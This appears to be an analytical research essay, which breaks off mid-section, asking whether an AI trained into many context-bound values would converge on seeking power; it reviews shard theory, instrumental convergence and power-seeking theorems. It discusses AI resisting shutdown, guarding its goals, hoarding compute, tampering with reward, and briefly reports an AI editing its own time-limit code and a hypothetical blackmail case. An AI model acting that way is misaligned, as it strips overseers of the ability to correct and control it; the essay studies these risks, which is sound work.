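# Whether an AI's many context-bound values would all favor seeking power

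## Context-bound values and subgoals that serve many goals

In discussions of AI risk, power means the ability to achieve many different goals, whether through resources, information, open options or continuing to run. An old argument in AI safety holds that a capable AI would seek power almost regardless of what its designers built it to do. The agent in this argument usually has one goal. *AGI-08 Talk*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), describes a chess-playing robot that would resist anyone trying to turn it off, because it could not play chess while switched off. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), imagines a machine whose only final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) is to calculate decimals of pi, and argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

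Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing a goal like that into them. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical score called reward, and is adjusted by an algorithm so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This may well leave an agent with many separate tendencies and nothing that ranks them. For example, it might steer toward passing tests when it is writing code and toward calming the user down when a user is upset. Each of these is a context-bound value, a learned tendency that steers toward some kind of outcome but influences decisions only in certain situations. A value is active when the present situation gives it influence over the decision, and inactive otherwise.

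An agent with many context-bound values might seek power even though it has no single goal for power to serve, because power could serve nearly all of its values at once.

### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally do not want reward, at least when they are trained with the family of methods known as policy gradients. Textbooks can suggest otherwise, because they often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. If a trained agent did want reward, it would have a single goal, and the question of whether its many values would all favor seeking power would not arise.

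The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, shows why. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and reward *R* follows. Training then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the network's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and α is a small constant. The gradient term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Reward only sets how far to move in that direction, or backwards if it is negative. The training rule uses *R*, but it doesn't require the network to represent reward or plan to get it. A positive reward makes the action more likely in *s*, and in other situations only to the extent that the network treats them as similar to *s*, which is why the values are described as "context-bound".

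Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but later withdrew this, saying it was not true of policy gradients in general. His weaker claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and by doing so builds habits of thought into the agent.

Turner's main illustration is a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", the knowledge that the shop is nearby, and the routine for getting a slice to the mouth. These become more likely in similar situations, and none of them is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same meal would have made them care a little more about reward itself.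 So a desire for reward can form, but it forms most directly when thoughts about reward are already influencing decisions.

The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will never have acted for the sake of button presses. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of picking up trash.

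One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as hard for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. This shows that a wish for reward is not inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks could favor it, because each task strengthens its own habits while every task could strengthen a thought about reward. A language model has also been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so such thoughts are available to strengthen from the beginning. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an independent review of Turner's ideas, sketches another route,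 in which a strong bonus for exploration makes an agent curious enough to tamper with its own reward. This requires eight conditions to hold at once, but the review finds each of them reasonable enough to make the outcome at least plausible.

The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because an agent that has come to want reward among other things still has several values.

### Shard theory

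Turner and Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, built a theory of values on this account of reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives their definition of human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by past reinforcement. They call these influences shards. The term is broader than "value" in ordinary speech, since a weakness for donuts counts as a shard but few people would list donuts among their values.

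Their standard example is a baby drinking juice. The taste of sugar triggers a built-in reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever brought the juice to the baby's mouth. At first this is little more than a reflex to grab juice when it is in view. Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings and building a world model, an internal picture of where things are and what leads to what. The juice shard becomes directed at juice as an object in that model, more than at the sweet sensation or the reward, so it can steer the baby toward juice that is out of sight.

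Other shards, for toys or for the company of adults, use the same world model. A baby may waver between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice as one shard and then the other gains influence, which would be odd behavior in an agent with one goal.

In shard theory, the agent has a planner that searches for actions leading to a wanted outcome, and active shards "bid" to influence it rather than planning themselves. A bid is anything that has tended to push the planner toward plans the shard favors, such as bringing up a memory of drinking juice at the right moment. Reinforcement shapes the bids too, and it cannot strengthen a bid that has never occurred, so there is no reason to expect the juice shard to find a clever new way of influencing the planner, however well it would work. But the same planner does the searching whichever shard is active, and it can use everything the agent knows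 about the world. Much of the disagreement over power-seeking is about whether the shards' limited ability to strategize matters more than the planner they share.

The theory is vague on this point. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who set out its claims in late 2022, complained that a shard has no precise definition and that nobody had a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Chan added that the theory does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host asked Pope whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, and Pope declined to choose an answer for lack of evidence.

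Some early evidence came in 2023, when Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They found that it pursued different goals in different contexts, sometimes heading for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner, the region where the cheese had always been during training.

The question about power arises for any agent with context-bound values, however the agent acquired them and however they affect its planning. It therefore does not depend on shard theory being right in detail.

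### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when a person saves money to buy a house. Some subgoals help with many different goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve oneself, protect one's goals from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

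Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain subgoals raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These are convergent instrumental subgoals, and Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can go on working toward its goal;
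- goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), because an agent whose goals have changed will stop working toward the old ones;
- cognitive enhancement, including better information;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning what the agent has into what it wants;
- resource acquisition.

Bostrom disliked calling convergent subgoals "drives". People have no drive to fill out a tax return, but most do it because failing to would interfere with much else they want. An agent likewise has reason to pursue a convergent subgoal only while doing so serves its other goals. The argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Information that will never change an agent's decisions normally has no value to it, and if rivals already hold all the resources within reach, trying to expand may be a waste. But a modest goal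 doesn't necessarily stop an agent from seeking resources. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, provided the extra checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about.

Shard theorists accept at least some of this. Turner quotes Pope's suggestion that the trash-collecting robot would probably want control of the reward button after all, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values in ways the robot would not endorse. Pope calls this convergent power-seeking, as distinct from reward-seeking.

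Bostrom's thesis is that a few means are useful to most possible agents, even though their final goals differ. Later theorems about power-seeking make versions of this claim precise. Applying the thesis to context-bound values means comparing many values within one agent instead of many agents. Goal-content integrity is the subgoal these values are least likely to share, because a change that damages one value may suit another. Resources, information and continued operation seem more likely to be useful to most of them.

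### Does the agent need a utility function?

Omohundro also argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as a utility function, a single consistent scoring of outcomes that accounts for all of an agent's choices.

Omohundro illustrates the idea with three cities. Suppose an agent chooses Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Memphis over Chicago. Scores of 3 for Memphis, 2 for New York and 1 for Chicago account for every choice. Now suppose it chooses Chicago over Memphis instead. No scores will fit, because Memphis would have to score higher than New York, New York higher than Chicago, and Chicago higher than Memphis. If each trip costs $10, the agent will pay to go from Chicago to New York, again to reach Memphis, and a third time to return to Chicago, ending up $30 poorer and back where it started. Omohundro argues that a system able to inspect and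 rewrite itself would find and remove such weaknesses unless doing so took too many resources.

An agent with context-bound values can easily make inconsistent choices. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, mentions people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Pope points out that an agent with one fixed score for eating Oreos and another for fitness would weigh the two and have no reason to keep Oreos out of the house. People do have a reason, because what they prefer when planning their week differs from what they prefer with an Oreo in front of them.

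Whether such an agent would eventually become consistent is an open question. Pope used to think that shards would strike every bargain that benefited them all, but no longer does, because the agent would have to predict the contexts it will face and weight each shard accordingly, which could take an exponentially large amount of computation. Bostrom makes a related point that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that does not expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. One can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behavior after the fact, but such a function predicts nothing, and Pope notes that one can do the same for a rock. If agents had to become consistent before they sought power, there would be real doubt about whether an agent with context-bound values would ever seek it.

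### The argument in four premises

The argument for power-seeking from context-bound values does without that step:

1. Training produces many context-bound values. Reinforcement learning strengthens particular actions in particular kinds of situation, and the agent ends up with separate tendencies instead of one goal.
2. The same means serve most of these values. More computing time, wider access to systems, better information and continued operation help with debugging a program, and they also help with running an experiment or managing someone's calendar. The means that most or all of the agent's values would favor are their shared core.
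3. The active values recognize and choose those means. In a given situation the agent's planner, working for whichever values are active, finds that something in the shared core would help and selects it.
4. The resulting behavior amounts to power-seeking across contexts. The choices add up to an agent that gains and keeps power in most of the situations it meets, even though it may not value power for its own sake.

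The premise about shared means is mostly a claim about the world. Whether computing time helps with calendars, for example, depends little on the structure of the agent's mind. The premise about recognizing and choosing those means is a claim about the agent's mind, and shard theory's vagueness about bids and planners causes the most trouble here. Some versions of the theory would make this premise easier to support by having the more strategic shards take control of the others, but that would bring the agent closer to having a single goal again.

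The main objection is that a value active only in some contexts need not guide planning in others. Even if power would serve twenty of an AI's values, the AI may be no more inclined to seek it than if power served only the value active at the time.

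## How different values in one agent can favor the same means

That objection assumes for the sake of argument that power would serve all twenty of the AI's values. Bostrom's thesis does not quite settle whether it would, because the thesis compares agents. It concerns, for example, how many of a hundred AIs, each with one final goal, would have a use for more computing time. The argument about context-bound values depends on how many of a single AI's hundred values more computing time would serve.

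The two counts can differ. The hundred AIs don't have to agree, so one can hoard computing time while another gives it away. The values inside one agent share a planner and a budget, and the agent has to choose a single action for all the values that are active. Most formal work also treats the goals of possible agents as random draws from a huge space, whereas one agent's values come from one training process. If that process consisted mostly of programming tasks, more computing time might help satisfy nearly all of those values. If it penalized the agent on every task for going over budget, few of them might favor asking for more.

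An argument made by a commenter in an online discussion of AI risk falls somewhere between the two counts. Suppose a system receives a different goal in every new session. Nearly all of those goals would be easier to achieve with resources, information and continued operation, so in each session the system would work out that these things help and pursue them. It would behave consistently even though none of its final goals carried over. The commenter allowed that a particular system might skip some of these subgoals, especially any that conflicted directly with its goal. The other participant replied that the lack of a lasting goal still makes a large difference to safety, because developers who can set the goal for each session can also add a rule that takes priority over it, such as never doing anything they would disapprove of if they fully understood it.

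The argument from context-bound values is nearly the same as this one, with "context" in place of "session". The main difference is that several context-bound values can be active at once and may favor different actions, so the argument needs an account of how they combine.

### When every active value agrees

A simple account is that the agent, in context *c*, picks the action *a* with the highest total score:

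S(a, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · Qᵢ(a)

Qᵢ(a) is how well action *a* serves value *i*, counting both the action's benefits and its drawbacks. The weight wᵢ(c) is how strongly context *c* activates value *i*. It is positive for an active value and zero for an inactive one. Nobody has shown that trained networks add up their values like this, and shard theory doesn't specify how values combine, but the model is good enough to show what would happen if the values agreed.

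Suppose every active value favors *a* over *b*, so that Qᵢ(a) is greater than Qᵢ(b) wherever wᵢ(c) is positive. Subtracting one total from the other gives

S(a, c) − S(b, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · [Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(b)]

Each active value adds a positive weight times a positive difference to this sum, and each inactive value adds zero. So if at least one value is active, the sum is positive and *a* beats *b*, whatever the weights are.

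For example, an AI might have to choose between keeping an allocation of computing time and releasing it:

| | Passing tests | Answering users quickly | Finishing an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, keeping scores 0.77 and releasing scores 0.42. If answering users has a weight of 0.8 and the other two values have 0.1 each, keeping scores 0.65 and releasing scores 0.51. Even if answering users is the only active value, keeping still scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.55.

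The result holds for any rule under which the agent does better overall when every active value does better, so it doesn't depend on adding the values' scores. An agent that looked only at whichever active value was doing worst would also keep the allocation, and so would one that picked an active value at random and followed it. The values don't need a common scale either, because the proof never compares scores on different values. This generality is useful because we know little about how real networks combine their values.

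But the proof only compares two actions. A third, such as trading the allocation for faster network access, could beat both. A small change in the scores can also break the agreement between the values. Suppose the AI has to justify the allocation every week, and the paperwork lowers the score for keeping it by 0.1 on each value. Answering users now favors release, by 0.55 to 0.5. Keeping the allocation still scores higher when all three values have equal weight. But if the experiment is not active, the AI will release the allocation whenever answering users has more than four fifths of the remaining weight.

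Qᵢ has to include what the agent gives up to get a means, because a means can be useful to every value even if none of them favors trying to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue many ends, but that trying to become one would take more time than the wealth is worth.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a precise condition under which every value would favor the same action. Each action leaves the agent able to bring about some set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. If every lottery the AI could bring about after releasing the allocation is also possible after keeping it, then keeping it is at least as good according to every value. This is because the best lottery in a set is at least as good as the best lottery in any of its subsets.

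Tarsney also proves a stronger result for cases where the smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. Every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will then choose the larger set, and may take some risk or give something up to get it. This is because moving a small amount of probability from a worse outcome to a better one in the smaller set's best lottery produces a better lottery that still belongs to the larger set. Tarsney's agents have one goal each, but the proof works for each goal separately, so it also applies to the values inside one agent if, for each value, the agent can be expected to later carry out the plan that serves that value best.

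Several of Bostrom's convergent subgoals come close to meeting the condition. An agent that keeps running can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney makes a similar case for money, energy and computing power, but admits that this case requires more idealization, since no resource helps with everything. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set of options will rarely contain all of another.

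### Counting the goals that favor more options

Even if all goals rarely favor the same means, most of them may often do so. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) makes this idea precise for a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every state. A trained agent need not want reward, so *R* is better thought of here as the scores that some goal gives to states.

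Let V*(s, γ) be the most reward that the agent can collect from state *s* onward if it plans perfectly, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent looks further ahead.

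Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can stay there or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such states to choose from, its power is 3/4. The more states the agent can reach, the better the best of them is likely to be, even though the agent doesn't know in advance which one will score highest under a given goal.

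One could apply the same measure to a single agent by averaging over its values, but an average can hide disagreement. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is the best choice for two thirds of the reward functions. Similarly, if an agent has three values and an action raises its score on one by 0.7 but lowers its score on each of the other two by 0.1, the average rises by about 0.17 even though the other two values favor not taking the action.

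Their main theorems are about majorities of goals, so the results depend on which goals are counted. If every goal under consideration rewarded only being switched off, for example, then being switched off would be the most powerful state. To avoid favoring some goals from the start, the theorems compare each reward function with its permutations, which are the versions produced by shuffling the same numbers among the states.

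*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal scores these three outcomes 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death scores highest in two of the six orders and a fruit scores highest in the other four, so staying alive is best in four cases out of six. Survival is favored more often because each order that favors death can be turned into two that favor survival, by swapping death's score with either the cherry's or the apple's.

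The general theorem uses the same kind of swap. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, meaning that relabeling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that the agent can reach these options only by taking the action in question. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor the first action as favor the second. A related result covers agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. If being switched off is a state the agent can never leave, and it could settle in other states instead, most permutations make it best to avoid that state.

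These results assume a perfect planner. Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption and require only that the decision-maker be "retargetable", meaning that suitable changes to its settings redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* such changes, and all of them produce different settings, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable.

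Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects items such as keys and swords while avoiding traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for keys and swords could not have sent it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores well can go wherever the reward is, and for most settings of those rewards it will leave the first room, because far more outcomes lie outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

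In an agent with context-bound values, the planner would be the retargetable part, and the active value would be its setting. The better the planner is at serving whichever value is active, the more means the agent's values should have in common. An agent that cannot use extra computing time has no reason to want it under any of its values.

But the theorems count permutations, and an agent's actual values are not permutations of one another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers try to choose good rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that facts about permuted values are of little use in predicting how a given agent will act. The theorems support the argument about context-bound values only if training produces values that are spread over outcomes roughly as the permutations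 are, and the mathematics cannot show whether it does.

### A gridworld of shapes

Realistic goals don't assign a separate number to every possible state. In Pac-Man, points depend on things like how many dots the player has eaten, not on every detail of the screen. Learned values are probably similar. The baby's juice shard, for example, was directed at juice, wherever the juice was.

Turner has worked through a small gridworld that takes this into account. The agent starts in the middle. If it goes left, the only shape it can reach is a triangle. If it goes right, it can reach a circle or a star. A goal is a list of three coefficients, one for each shape, and the agent tries to end up on the shape with the highest coefficient. If the coefficients are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the shapes. The triangle gets the 3 in two of them, and the other four, or two thirds, favor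 going right.

For individual squares, the general theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favor the right, so taking features into account strengthens the result in this case. It can also weaken the result, as when a goal depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. There is then one way to favor each, even if staying alive would let the agent reach thousands of different states.

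Suppose a single agent has three values, one for each shape. The values for circles and stars both favor going right, and the value for triangles favors going left. The proof about weights requires all the values to agree, and here only two of the three do, so the agent will go left when its value for triangles is the only active one. After going right, the agent has to end up on the circle or the star, so the two values that agreed on the first step favor different second steps. Values can similarly agree on getting computing time but conflict over its use, since an hour spent on an experiment is not available for answering users.

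The result can also fail altogether if the goal counts every shape as bad. Suppose the coefficients are −1, −2 and −3, and the agent can stay at the start, where there is no shape and the score is 0. Staying there beats going to any of the three shapes. Shuffling the coefficients doesn't change this, because they are all still negative, so the extra shape on the right gives the agent no reason to go there. Making one coefficient positive restores the result, since shuffling puts it on the circle or the star two times in three. Removing the option to stay at the start also restores it, because the agent then has to choose the least bad shape, which is more likely to be on the right.

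Something similar would happen in a strategy game such as StarCraft II if the reward depended on the resources a player held at the end. If at least one resource had a positive weight in the reward, a capable agent would gather it and try to stay alive. If all the weights were negative, the agent would get rid of whatever it had and then not care whether it lost.

Training an AI with penalties could produce values that steer it away from certain outcomes, such as deleting a user's files or exceeding a budget. If doing nothing reliably avoids the bad outcome, such a value gives the agent no reason to gain power. But if other people or programs might delete the files, the agent could need access and continued operation to protect them. How far an agent's values favor the same means may therefore depend on how many of them steer it toward outcomes rather than away from them.

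### How large is the shared core?

Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. Each desire assigns a number to every way the world might go. Every outcome is equally likely to get a high number, and knowing one number doesn't help predict the others. Gallow then asks which choices such an agent would be more likely than chance to make.

Given any two actions, random desires are just as likely to favor the first as the second. With three or more actions to choose from, Gallow finds three biases in which actions random desires favor.

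One bias is toward actions that leave less to chance. An action with uncertain results is worth an average of its good and bad outcomes, so it tends to rank in the middle. An action with a certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three available actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. This bias also does little to create a shared core, since different values may each favor a different certain outcome.

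Another is toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can pick whichever it likes better. If the possible results have independent scores from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times in three, because it gives the agent two chances at a good result instead of one. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Of the items on the list, it does best in Gallow's analysis, but it is also the one that the values inside a single agent are least likely to share.

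The last bias is toward actions that allow more choices later. If an agent with random desires can take today's prize or wait for a different one on each of the next nine days, it will like today's prize best only one time in ten, so it will usually wait. Gallow warns that this bias is not the same as self-preservation. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing might lead to more choices.

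Gallow finds no general bias toward self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. An agent that enhanced its own mind might even leave more to chance, since it could not be sure what it would decide afterward.

This seems to conflict with the results of Turner and colleagues, but the two analyses make different assumptions about goals. Gallow allows a desire to concern any detail of how the world goes, including which action the agent took. So for every desire that makes gathering resources attractive, there is another that makes the gathering itself unattractive. Turner has similarly found that if goals can depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations, as many favor dying as surviving, and the tendency to seek power disappears. The tendency returns if goals can depend only on what the agent observes.

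The size of the shared core therefore depends on what an agent's values are about. Values about results, such as working code or a correct answer, should behave like the values for shapes. But training also strengthens values about how to act, such as asking permission before using more of a resource, and these can count against acquiring resources however useful they would be. A language model probably has both kinds of values, so neither analysis fits it exactly. Gallow's random desires seem too unstructured to describe a trained agent, so the missing biases are weaker evidence against a shared core than they first appear. The size of the core also depends on how far into the future the agent's values extend, as did Bostrom's argument about self-preservation.

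Even when all of an agent's values favor more power, which option gives more power may differ from one value to another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

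Suppose an agent faces four equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the chance of one to 1/2, with the rest staying equally likely. If a goal counts three of the outcomes as good, ruling out the bad one guarantees success, while raising the chance of a good one gives only a 5/6 chance of success. If a second goal counts just one outcome as good, its chance of success is 1/3 when the agent rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 when the agent makes the good one more likely. Both goals favor control over what happens, but the first favors ruling out an outcome and the second favors making one more likely.

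An AI could well have some values that are easy to satisfy and others that are hard to satisfy. Keeping a database intact is easy, because almost any action will do unless it loses the data, while finding a proof is hard, because most attempts fail. The first value might favor backups and permission to stop other programs, and the second might favor computing time for many attempts. Whether the two values share a core of favored means in a given situation could then depend on whether an available option helps with both.

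Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be more useful for achieving a goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a realistic chance of getting it would be tempted to try under most goals, unless it could expect to do very well without it or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. If even the most powerful agents have to live among many others, and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. The values in one agent are thus most likely to agree about power when a great deal of it is within reach, which isn't the case when an AI is deciding whether to keep some computing time.

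## Why usefulness to each value does not settle what the whole agent does

Even if power would serve nearly all of an agent's values, the agent may not seek it. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, and that fears of an AI catastrophe depend on a third:

- Goal Realization: some means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
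- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

For an agent with one goal, the first two claims differ little. If gaining power would advance that goal more than anything else the agent could do, the agent cares about nothing that could count against gaining it. An agent with several goals may have other values that weigh against gaining power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with no chance of getting caught. Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and would not abandon these even for a large gain.

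Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same point about self-preservation. Continued operation may help with one of an agent's goals and get in the way of another, such as respecting what people want. To predict that the agent will resist shutdown, one would have to show that continued operation helps with its whole set of goals. That requires assumptions about which goals the agent has, how much weight it gives each, and how it settles conflicts between them.

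Some arguments for AI risk skip this step. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours imagines an AI that has picked up a collection of human-like goals, such as knowledge, play and gaining new skills. Money and computing power would help with all of these, so the group expects the AI to seek power. But an AI that learned its goals from people would presumably also learn some, such as honesty, that count against many ways of getting power. 80,000 Hours grants that guaranteed respect for humanity and strong opposition to causing harm might prevent a conflict, but doubts that developers can guarantee either. Tarsney is less sure that instilling such values will be hard, and treats power-seeking as a default tendency that training might or might not remove. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which values training will produce and how strong they will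 be.

### Adding one opposing value

In the earlier example, all three of the AI's values favored keeping an allocation of computing time over releasing it. Suppose training also rewarded the AI for giving back resources it was not using, and so gave it a value for sharing. Under this value, keeping the allocation scores 0.1 and releasing it scores 0.9.

The value for passing tests scores the two options at 0.8 and 0.5, so it gains 0.3 from keeping the allocation, while the value for sharing loses 0.8. If these are the only active values and the agent adds up weighted scores, it keeps the allocation only if

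0.3 · w(tests) > 0.8 · w(sharing)

The weight on passing tests therefore has to be more than 8/3 of the weight on sharing, or about 73 percent of the total. With equal weights, the outcome depends on which other values are active:

| Active values | Keep | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests, sharing | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Passing tests, answering users, sharing | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Passing tests, answering users, finishing the experiment, sharing | 0.60 | 0.54 |

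In the middle row, two of the three active values favor keeping the allocation, but the AI releases it. Adding the experiment reverses the decision, because the experiment gains 0.7 if the AI keeps the allocation. Counting the values that power would serve is therefore a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

How the agent combines its active values didn't matter when they all agreed, but it matters when they disagree. An agent that considers only the active value doing worst would release the allocation in all three rows. One that picks an active value at random and follows it would keep the allocation half the time in the top row and three quarters of the time in the bottom row. If the value for sharing worked as an absolute prohibition, no gain to the other values could outweigh it.

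Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that some human values are absolute in this way, but that the great majority only help people choose among acceptable options. Thorstad's scruples seem to be somewhere in between, since Thorstad admits to sometimes bending them. If most of an AI's values are also matters of degree, an opposing value will restrain the AI in some situations but not in others.

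### Having no use for power, and opposing it

A value may neither favor nor oppose power. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of wanting to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store. A person with one dollar is as likely to succeed as a person with a million.

Sharadin uses the example to argue that calling resources useful requires a comparison. Getting an extreme amount of resources instead of none would help with almost any goal, but this is not very worrying, because an agent will rarely face only those two options. It would be more worrying if getting an extreme amount instead of a moderate amount helped with almost any goal. Sharadin argues that it doesn't, because for many goals, such as buying gum, a moderate amount is enough.

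This is a good reply to the claim that almost any single goal would lead an agent to seek extreme resources, but a much weaker reason to expect restraint from an agent with many values. A value with no use for extra computing time scores keeping it and releasing it equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. If an AI has nineteen such values and one that gains from the extra time, it will keep the time whenever that one value is active, however small its weight. The other nineteen would weigh against this only if getting the time interfered with them. For example, someone who wants gum right now has a reason not to spend the next ten years getting rich first, because that would delay the gum.

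Sharadin also mentions the goal of being middle-class, which great wealth would defeat. A value like this conflicts with having the power at all, but the values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank conflict with a way of getting money and are compatible with earning the same amount in salary.

Developers can't easily rely on values that oppose power in general. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith notes that an AI meant to run a company can't be averse to every kind of power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. In AI systems that people want to use, many of the values that oppose power-seeking will probably have to concern how the system gets power or what it does to people in the process.

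### Many values as a check on one another

Heylighen expects opposition between values to be normal in any intelligent agent. On this account, evolution gave living things many mechanisms for judging what to do, each triggered by different circumstances, rather than a single utility function. When one mechanism pushes toward an extreme course of action, others tend to counteract it. A new event can also change which one dominates, as when the crack of a twig frightens an animal into fleeing from something it was approaching. Heylighen thinks language models have a rudimentary version of this, because they learned from texts by people with many different values.

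This is close to the idea of context-bound values, but Heylighen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it, that variety protects against extreme behavior. This holds only if the values differ in what they favor. Values that are all served by more computing time do not moderate one another, however many there are.

Heylighen also expects the way language models plan to leave out the extreme subgoals in Bostrom's scenarios. No agent could check every sequence of actions that might lead to its goal. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, has more possible sequences than there are particles in the universe. Language models instead choose next steps that seem plausible in context, based on the human writing they learned from. Each step has to fit with common sense and ordinary ethics as well as lead toward the goal. A model asked to design a system that makes as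 many paperclips as possible would look into machinery and materials. It would never propose using human flesh, even if it knew a way to turn living tissue into paperclips.

The argument works well against bizarre plans but not against ordinary ones. Asking for a larger budget and holding on to useful access are very plausible steps, and human writing is full of people taking them. The difficulty of planning far ahead may even make resources more attractive. A business that can't list everything that might go wrong has good reason to keep cash in reserve, since cash will help with most problems. Heylighen is right that no agent could remove every possible obstacle to its plans, but extra resources are useful even when some obstacles remain.

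Reinforcement learning can also make a model likely to take steps that were rare in the text it first learned from. 80,000 Hours mentions an AI system for scientific research that tried to edit the code enforcing a time limit on its work. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail, but thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails (training to refuse unethical actions). If so, much of the protection comes from the guardrails rather than from the model's sense of what is plausible.

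### Whether the opposing value is active

An opposing value restrains an agent only if it is active when the agent has a chance to gain power. In Heylighen's own example of context-dependent values, people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry, so the value that should moderate their eating has the least influence when they are hungry.

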